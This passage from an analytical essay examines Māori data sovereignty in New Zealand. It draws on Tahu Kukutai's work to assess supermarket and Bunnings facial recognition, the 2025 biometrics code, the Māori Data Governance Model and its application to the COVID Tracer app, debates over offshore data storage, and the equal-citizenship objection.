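The inquiry did not settle whether the software was racially biased. According to its summary, the software came from overseas and lacked training data for the New Zealand population, so the office could not be completely confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that Foodstuffs had said the developer's datasets included Polynesian and Indigenous Australian people. The trial could have provided better evidence. Staff misidentified at least five shoppers, but Foodstuffs recorded no ethnicity data, citing privacy, so nobody can tell whether Māori were more likely to be affected. Solomon's experience shows that the harm is real, but one case cannot establish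 a racial pattern. A proper test would require recording more information about Māori shoppers, and under Kukutai's principles Māori would have a say in whether and how to do that.

Webster insisted on human checks to address the remaining risk of bias. Solomon's case shows that these checks can fail, because the people who reviewed the match confirmed the mistake.

Kukutai criticised the inquiry's results in a LinkedIn post that June. Biometric Update's *New Zealand biometrics code faces Māori criticism over consent* reports that one of her biggest concerns was the use of biometrics in public spaces. Deleting scans quickly reduces the risk of misuse, but shoppers still have to submit to a scan to buy food.

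### The retailers' safety case and the Bunnings rollout

Retailers say they need the technology to protect staff and customers from violence. The inquiry found that the trial reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence, though it advised caution about the results. Woolworths says incidents involving weapons in its supermarkets have risen 360 per cent in four years. At the hardware chain Bunnings, threatening incidents rose from 303 to 697 over four years, and repeat offenders accounted for 34 per cent of them.

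Facial recognition can warn staff only about people already on a watchlist, so on Bunnings' figures it could directly help with about a third of threatening incidents at most. Even so, preventing some of more than 200 such incidents would be a substantial benefit, including to Māori who work or shop there. The safety case is therefore a serious answer to the charge of overreach, but it doesn't address who should have authority over the data.

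Eleven large retailers signed a statement supporting facial recognition in June 2025, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. Bunnings began using it at two Hamilton stores in April 2026, extended it to the rest of the North Island from May and has since introduced it in all its New Zealand stores. In December, Woolworths said it was running a trial in two Auckland supermarkets.

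Bunnings did more than Foodstuffs to respond to Māori concerns. It hired Karaitiana Taiuru, the Māori data specialist, to advise on preventing bias, and it stores all its biometric data in New Zealand. In Te Ao Māori News' *Māori leaders question Bunnings' facial recognition rollout*, Taiuru says that after Foodstuffs' software wrongly matched Solomon, checkers in Australia repeated the mistake. Bunnings instead has two of its own staff check each match, trains them in cultural safety, and offers a process based on tikanga to anyone it misidentifies. Taiuru thinks Bunnings has gone "well above and beyond" other New Zealand stores, and that Māori may need to adapt tikanga to a technology already used worldwide.

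Janelle Riki-Waaka, who represents Māori interests at Digital Identity New Zealand, welcomes Bunnings' engagement with Māori but asks how anyone can be sure that hackers won't get the images. Bunnings says it could take up to 72 hours to delete a misidentified person's images. Mark Kopua, an expert in tā moko (traditional tattooing), says in te reo that capturing someone's image is theft if the person does not know who holds it. But Kopua accepts cameras at the border because travellers understand what they are for.

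Bunnings also points to a survey it commissioned of 1,000 New Zealanders, in which 93 per cent supported facial recognition if it improved safety by more than 10 per cent. The question assumed a safety benefit that retailers still have to demonstrate. National support also cannot replace Māori consent in a dispute about the rights of a minority.

### The cultural perspectives clause and the biometrics code

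Section 21(c) of the Privacy Act requires the Privacy Commissioner to "take account of cultural perspectives on privacy". Kukutai calls this unique internationally and sees it as an opportunity to think more broadly about digital society. The duty is modest, however, because it applies to the Commissioner rather than to shops, and the Commissioner must consider these perspectives but need not follow them. The Act also has no clause on Te Tiriti.

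When the Commissioner drafted a code for biometric data, a team from Tikanga in Technology, a research programme on Māori approaches to digital technology, tried to get more out of this duty. Kukutai, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Submission on Office of the Privacy Commissioner exposure draft*, supported having a code and asked for much stronger terms:

- a ban on identifying people remotely in publicly accessible places, including supermarkets, with possible exceptions for law enforcement where its use is "demonstrated as critical";
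- a provision on Te Tiriti, with independent Māori oversight of the cultural effects of biometric systems;
- published, plain-language assessments of each system, including its effects on tikanga, and active consultation with Māori beforehand;
- protection for moko kauae and mataora, the facial tattoos of women and men, which the team said had a strong case for exemption from any biometric processing;
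- storage of biometric information within New Zealand's legal jurisdiction.

The team also objected that the draft had changed consent from a general requirement to an optional safeguard. They argued that consent means little unless people have a reasonable alternative, and asked what someone should do if the only convenient supermarket scans every face. They acknowledged that evidence on biometric bias in New Zealand is "thin", but said bias was a matter of justice and fundamental rights that a technical fix alone would not resolve.

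The requested exemption for people with moko would be difficult to put into practice, because a camera system has to process a face to find the moko. In a shop, the exemption would amount to a ban or require a separate entrance. The possible exception for law enforcement is hard to square with the rest of the argument, because much of the evidence from Cormack and Kukutai concerns police and prisons. The team limited that exception to critical uses but did not say who would decide what counts as critical.

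The Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 took effect on 3 November 2025 for new systems and on 3 August 2026 for existing ones. An organisation must show that its system is necessary and proportionate, and that it has considered less intrusive options. Under the test in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Is your biometric system proportionate*, it weighs the privacy risk against the benefit. It must also consider the cultural effects on Māori. The code restricts some uses, such as inferring people's emotions or ethnicity, but it does not ban facial recognition in shops or make consent a general requirement.

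Kukutai called the code a step in the right direction but much weaker than many Māori groups had expected. She said consent, limits on scraping images from the web and cultural considerations had dropped out of the code over time, and that the Commissioner had faced pressure from industry groups such as NZTech. Successive drafts support her account of what changed but do not show that lobbying caused the changes.

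The organisation that wants to use the system carries out the cultural assessment, which remains the main way for tikanga to influence a decision. Taiuru says the code obliges stores to engage with Māori and that most are not genuinely doing so. Tukaki (2026), in *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*, reports that the Commissioner wants recognition of Māori perspectives to accompany privacy protection. That falls short of the independent oversight Kukutai's team requested.

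### Māori algorithmic sovereignty

Privacy codes regulate personal information, but many of the objections to risk scores concern a system's purpose and what officials do with its results. In *Māori algorithmic sovereignty*, Brown, Wilson and colleagues (2023) extend the six principles of Māori data sovereignty to algorithms. They define an algorithmic system as an iterative decision-making process driven by humans, data and computational algorithms. This includes the people who pay for the system, the problem they want to solve and the decisions they base on its output. Māori algorithmic sovereignty is the idea that such systems should be subject to Māori laws and governance if they use Māori data or are applied to Māori people or to environments in which Māori have rights or interests. It would therefore cover a facial recognition system trained entirely on foreign faces if a New Zealand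 shop used that system on Māori customers.

The idea is closely related to Kukutai's work, but she is not one of the paper's ten authors and its details are not hers. Brown and colleagues cite her work and build on the principles of the network she helped to found. Their funding came from Tikanga in Technology, the programme in which she works on privacy and data governance.

Most of the principles carry over with small changes. Transparency now covers the whole system as well as the origin of the data, and Māori communities must give free, prior and informed consent to both the development and the use of any algorithm applied to them. Brown and colleagues also add a right of redress, which allows Māori to challenge a result. To investigate a system already in use, they propose first measuring whether its results are biased against Māori. If so, investigators use the principles to question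 each part of the system, fix the problems they find and measure again. Brown and colleagues consider such repairs second best and would prefer systems built on tikanga from the start.

One example is Identity Check, a facial recognition tool that the Department of Internal Affairs had been developing since 2019. By September 2023, the Ministry of Social Development, which runs the welfare system, was describing the tool's risk of racial bias as "unconfirmed", according to RNZ's *Māori being used as 'guinea pigs' for facial recognition tech* (2023). The department had run no tests in New Zealand specifically for racial bias. Brown and colleagues' method therefore could not get past its first step until someone tested the tool on Māori faces.

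Their questions are still useful in the meantime. On authority, they ask what control Māori have at each stage of development. The ministry planned to tell its Māori and Pasifika reference groups about the possible bias, which is much less than giving Māori control over a tool already four years in development. On consent, the question is whether the necessary communities have agreed. The Māori Reference Group accepted the technology on the grounds that it would gradually improve, but an advisory group is not the affected communities, and its members could not be fully informed about a risk that nobody had measured. The principle of redress raises the more practical question of what a person can do if the tool wrongly rejects their face.

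These questions give officials clear tasks, starting with a bias test and a way to appeal, but are less help in deciding whether to go ahead. The reference group was willing to accept the tool, but a Māori technology ethicist told RNZ that the government was letting technology companies use Māori as guinea pigs. Brown and colleagues would leave the decision to Māori, though it is still unsettled who speaks for them.

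## What does Kukutai want governments and companies to do, and has New Zealand done it?

Kukutai's most detailed instructions to officials are in the *Māori Data Governance Model* (2023), of which she is lead author. She, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues wrote it for the whole public service under an agreement between Stats NZ and the Data Iwi Leaders Group, whose operational arm, Te Kāhui Raraunga, published it. The authors wanted the Model to be mandatory and warned that without new powers behind it, it could end up as voluntary guidance.

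### The eight pillars

| Pillar | Main instructions to agencies |
|---|---|
| Capacity and workforce | Stop producing analysis that blames Māori or treats them as deficient; invest in Māori data specialists |
| Infrastructure | Share decisions about data systems with Māori; spread data across local systems instead of one central store |
| Collection | Collect only necessary data, with the support of at least one Māori collective that has rights in it |
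| Protection | Protect the privacy of groups as well as individuals; prefer storage in New Zealand |
| Access, sharing and repatriation | Remove fees and technical barriers; return data to Māori |
| Use and reuse | Get consent for further uses; test algorithms and disclose them |
| Quality and system integrity | Adopt Māori data standards; record harms and accept sanctions |
| Classification | Identify Māori data and record its origin and sensitivity |

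The last pillar supports all the others, since an agency cannot protect or return data that it has not identified.

Repatriation is the most demanding instruction. In full repatriation, an agency hands the data to Māori, deletes its own copies, and asks for temporary access if it needs the data again. Māori can allow exceptions, such as a disaster backup. In partial repatriation, a community receives digital copies while the agency keeps the originals. Ngāti Tiipa, the hapū in the whakapapa study, obtained copies of colonial land records this way. Kukutai and colleagues accept partial repatriation as a step towards full repatriation because many iwi and hapū cannot yet afford the staff and equipment to look after their data.

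Full repatriation suits genealogies and recordings of elders. It is harder to apply to records that a ministry uses to pay benefits or plan hospitals. Deleting those records could create the kind of gaps in official data that Kukutai complains about elsewhere. The Model leaves the split between agency-held and Māori-held data to later negotiation.

Kukutai and colleagues propose a Chief Māori Data Steward as an option for enforcing the rules. The role would have the same standing as the Government Chief Data Steward, a role held by the head of Stats NZ. The new steward could monitor agencies, hold them to account for misuse and set expectations for private companies, including multinationals. They suggest that an independent public body might work better than another post inside a department. If an agency acted in bad faith, Māori would decide the consequences, which could include a rāhui,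 a temporary prohibition during which the data would go into a vault.

### What the Model requires of algorithms

Twenty-seven agencies had signed the government's Algorithm Charter by 2023. Signatories rate each algorithm by how likely it is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, and publicly report those rated moderate or high risk. Kukutai and colleagues welcome the charter but consider it too weak. A review of its first year found that many agencies did not know how to put its principles into practice, and the government's Data Ethics Advisory Group had not met since October 2020.

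The Model sets out three minimum rights for Māori:

- to know whether anyone is using their data to develop or train algorithms;
- to be free from data practices that are deceptive, manipulative, coercive, discriminatory or harmful, whether or not anyone intended the harm;
- to interrogate and influence the practices that affect them, including algorithms already in use.

The list leaves out the right to opt out of algorithm training, which is in a privacy paper Kukutai co-authored the same year. The Model's consent rules partly make up for this, because they say agencies should get active agreement before reusing data. Kukutai and her co-authors also propose a plain-language public register of government algorithms that might harm Māori. Their rules cover technology that agencies buy, such as facial recognition tools.

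Consent is especially difficult for the school Equity Index, which the government uses to distribute funding. The index draws on 27 variables from the Integrated Data Infrastructure, the linked government database, to estimate how disadvantaged each school's students are. Kukutai and colleagues object that students never opted in, and that officials use the analysis only to adjust funding, without asking why those variables are associated with low achievement. But an index based only on families who agreed could miss many of the most disadvantaged, who may have good reason to distrust officials, and their schools could lose money. The Model allows agencies to depart from consent if they justify it clearly and involve Māori in the decision, which is probably the more realistic safeguard for the Equity Index.

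### The COVID Tracer app

In 2024 Kukutai and three colleagues turned the Model into a checklist of 24 criteria and applied it to the NZ COVID Tracer app. The Ministry of Health had released the app in May 2020 to help find people exposed to the virus. Users scanned QR codes to keep a diary of where they had been, and a Bluetooth feature added later logged which phones had been nearby. Kukutai and her colleagues examined official documents and interviews, then rated each criterion as met, partly met or not met.

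The app met seven criteria, partly met seven and failed nine. West counts eight as partly met, but one of those, on consent to the open release of Māori data, did not apply because the ministry had released none.

The app did best on individual privacy and consent. It collected only the data it needed, complied with privacy law and let users see their own records. Nobody could force them to use the app or to give its data to officials, and the ministry shared the data only with consent. The app also passed on the durability of its infrastructure and its potential to benefit Māori.

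Most of the failures concerned Māori authority. The assessors found no Māori role in decisions about the data, no investment in Māori expertise, no Māori priorities in the design and no accountability to Māori for the algorithms. The ministry stored the data it received on Amazon servers in Sydney and had no process for returning data to iwi. It also had no Māori data standards, classification or labels.

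Several of the measures rated as partial took no specific account of Māori. For example, the ministry had analysed the privacy risks, but not the risks to Māori in particular. Ethnicity played no part in how the app worked, but the app had no te reo version, and communities with fewer smartphones got too little help. On collective privacy, the documents did not discuss letting Māori groups trace contacts in their own communities.

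The Model had praised the app as an example of decentralised design, because the diary stayed on the user's phone. The later assessment rated decentralisation as only partly met, because once an infected person handed over the diary, the ministry held it centrally, gave many contact tracers access and kept it for a relatively long time.

The ratings depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, and the assessors applied a 2023 standard to an app the ministry had built in an emergency three years earlier. They relied largely on documents, so a project with good but unrecorded discussions with Māori could score badly. A pass does not show that the app worked. It passed on potential benefit to Māori even though the assessors considered its overall effectiveness low because contact tracers had not made full use of it. Even so, the results show that careful privacy engineering can satisfy many of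 the Model's requirements for individuals while leaving Māori with almost no collective say.

### The recommendations to the United Nations and the missing laws

In the December 2024 paper for the United Nations seminar, Kukutai extends these demands to other countries and to companies. States should protect Indigenous data sovereignty through "bespoke laws, policies and frameworks". States, companies and civil society organisations that collect, hold or process Indigenous data should practise Indigenous data governance, including when deductive or generative AI systems use the data. They should implement a country's existing governance framework, or start with the CARE principles if it has none.

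Kukutai does not define deductive AI, but she presumably means systems that draw conclusions about people, such as risk-scoring tools. Since her definition of data governance includes free, prior and informed consent, a company would apparently need a community's permission before training either kind of system on that community's data. The paper does not explain who would enforce this. The New Zealand government could write such terms into its contracts, but they would not bind a foreign developer that sells nothing to the government. Only legislation could bind that developer, and Kukutai and colleagues acknowledge that governments have struggled to exercise jurisdiction over large technology companies.

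Kukutai identifies two laws that New Zealand lacks. One would recognise Māori data as a taonga under Article 2 of Te Tiriti and uphold Māori ownership of it as a collective right. The other would protect Māori intellectual property. The Waitangi Tribunal examined this in its 2011 report on taonga works, known as Wai 262, but Kukutai notes that no such law has followed. Copyright is a poor substitute because it normally belongs to an author or company and eventually expires, whereas guardianship passes down the generations.

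The Data and Statistics Act 2022 is a partial exception. It recognises the Crown's responsibility to give effect to Treaty principles in data and statistics. The Government Statistician must recognise Māori interests in how the government collects and uses data for official statistics and research, and must help Māori build the capability to do this work. Kukutai thinks the Act and the Stats NZ agreement with iwi leaders give Māori opportunities to influence official statistics. But the Act does not specify who owns the data, and these duties apply to the Statistician, not to police or AI developers.

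Kukutai and colleagues say a Māori data law has a precedent in the 2017 act that made the Whanganui River a legal person. The act shows that Parliament can create new legal forms to recognise Māori relationships. But a river has a fixed location and known communities along its banks, while a dataset can exist in many copies and concern dozens of iwi, so a data law would need to specify which iwi hold the rights.

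Two of the Model's other suggestions would not need a new act. The Privacy Commissioner could issue a code on Māori information, though Māori groups' disappointment with the biometrics code suggests this route has limits. The official who leads data policy across government could set Māori data standards under the Public Service Act, with a minister's approval, and agency heads would have to implement them.

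### Where to store Māori data

Government policy requires agencies to adopt cloud services, and most have moved at least some of their data overseas. In RNZ's *Head in the clouds?*, Kukutai objects that most agencies are doing this without adequate engagement. She wants Māori involved in "system-level decisions", and points out that the policy affects all New Zealanders' data.

In the United Nations paper, Kukutai lists "halting the offshoring of Māori data" among the Model's directives. Under the Model's own, softer wording, storage in New Zealand should be the preferred option "wherever possible and practicable", and a ban on sending particular kinds of Māori data overseas is only one possible policy.

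The main argument for storing data in New Zealand is that foreign governments can demand data held in their countries. An Australian law passed in 2018 lets authorities compel companies to hand over data stored in Australia, even if it is encrypted. Local storage does not solve the problem if a foreign company owns the servers. The United States CLOUD Act allows American law enforcement to demand data from US-based technology companies wherever they store it. In The Spinoff in 2020, Kukutai and her co-authors wrote that it was unclear who had jurisdiction over such data. The 2023 Model is more definite about jurisdiction, and adds that a global provider's staff abroad can usually access data on its New Zealand servers.

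Te Tumu Paeroa, a Māori organisation that administers Māori land for its owners, chose this kind of arrangement in 2024, when it agreed to become an anchor tenant in Microsoft's New Zealand data centres. West thinks the deal could be a step towards local storage, but cites a 2022 paper in which Kukutai and others say a foreign-owned provider with local servers is similar in many ways to an offshore one.

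The iwi-run alternative is Te Pā Tūwatawata, a storage network developed by Te Kāhui Raraunga. It would keep data at marae, on equipment that Māori own and under the protocols of each iwi and hapū. Because no single site would hold all the data, the whole network would be harder to compromise. Kukutai described it as a pilot in December 2024, and in November 2025 West still expected it to launch that year.

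Agencies that favour offshore storage cite lower costs and better security. According to Scoop's *Maori Data Experts Challenge Government Moves To Offshore New Zealand Data*, the report on offshoring that Kukutai co-wrote disputes the assumption that local services are inherently less secure or reliable.

The two sides are partly talking about different risks. A large foreign provider may well be better at keeping out hackers, because it can pay for specialist staff and constant monitoring. A New Zealand owner offers better protection against foreign court orders. Encryption can reduce the legal risk if the customer keeps the keys, but agencies also use cloud services to process data, and the provider's machines usually have to read the data to do that. The case for a local owner is strong for whakapapa data, where control matters most to Māori, but hackers may be the greater threat to routine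 administrative records.

Cost is a serious obstacle for the marae network, which needs equipment, backups and trained people at many sites. For a sense of scale, Canada's federal government allocated CA$73 million in 2020 to a First Nations data governance strategy.

Kukutai's complaint about engagement is stronger than the case for a blanket rule against offshore storage. A report on offshoring published on data.govt.nz, the government's data website, acknowledges that its interviews with Māori did not give a definitive account of their views, which would take much wider engagement.

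### What New Zealand has adopted by late 2026

Parts of the Model have entered official practice. Guidance on the government website dns.govt.nz refers agencies to the Model and advises them to consider recording where Māori data came from and why it was collected before they agree to share it. It also recommends that agencies contact their internal Māori advisory teams early. The foreign ministry (MFAT) has gone further by adopting its own *Māori Data Governance Strategy* (2024), which includes a governance group, a detailed definition of Māori data and a roadmap. In the private sector, Payments NZ (2024), an industry body for payment systems, has published a summary of the Model's eight pillars.

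These steps fall well short of giving Māori authority over Māori data. Kukutai wrote in December 2024 that more agencies were mentioning Māori data sovereignty or governance in their documents, but that this had not meaningfully shifted control to Māori. West reached much the same conclusion a year later. Organisations still choose whether to adopt the frameworks, and those that express interest often lack concrete plans, funding or accountability.

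Brown, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that New Zealand universities have no internal way to track the Māori research data they hold, so they do not know how much exists. Until they can track this data, they cannot ask the right communities for consent or return anything to them.

The government's national AI strategy of July 2025 relies on existing laws instead of a dedicated AI law, and focuses on encouraging businesses to adopt the technology. This approach does not address Kukutai's objection about collective rights.

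Te Kāhui Raraunga has responded with an AI framework that builds on the Model. In it, according to RNZ, the organisation calls for a whole-of-government AI policy, an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter, an independent monitoring body and an open register of the algorithms that public agencies use. The proposals come from the organisation rather than from Kukutai, but the register closely resembles the one she and her co-authors requested in 2023.

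### The equal-citizenship objection

A Māori data law would also face the objection that rights defined by ethnicity conflict with equal citizenship. David Seymour, leader of the ACT Party, brought the general argument to Parliament in the Treaty Principles Bill of 2024. The bill, which Parliament rejected in April 2025, would have defined the principles of the Treaty in law, including that everyone is equal before the law. It was not about data, but by the same reasoning, if all citizens have an equal interest in how the state uses their records, no group should have an extra say because of its ancestry.

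The Treaty-based reply is that these rights come from an agreement, not from ethnicity as such. On this view, the Crown owes it to the political communities it made a treaty with to protect Māori data. Kukutai and colleagues also stress that non-Māori could still use the data, under clearer conditions.

This is a good answer for genealogies, songs and other knowledge that iwi and hapū have long looked after. It is less convincing for large government databases. Under the Model, data from Māori people remain Māori data even after an agency removes every ethnic identifier, and an agency may not exempt a dataset because only a small part of it is Māori. The Model would therefore cover almost every national database, and decisions about storing or linking a database would affect everyone in it. But Māori would share decisions about government data systems rather than make them alone. That is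 easier to reconcile with equal citizenship, although people who reject any separate Māori role in government would still oppose it.
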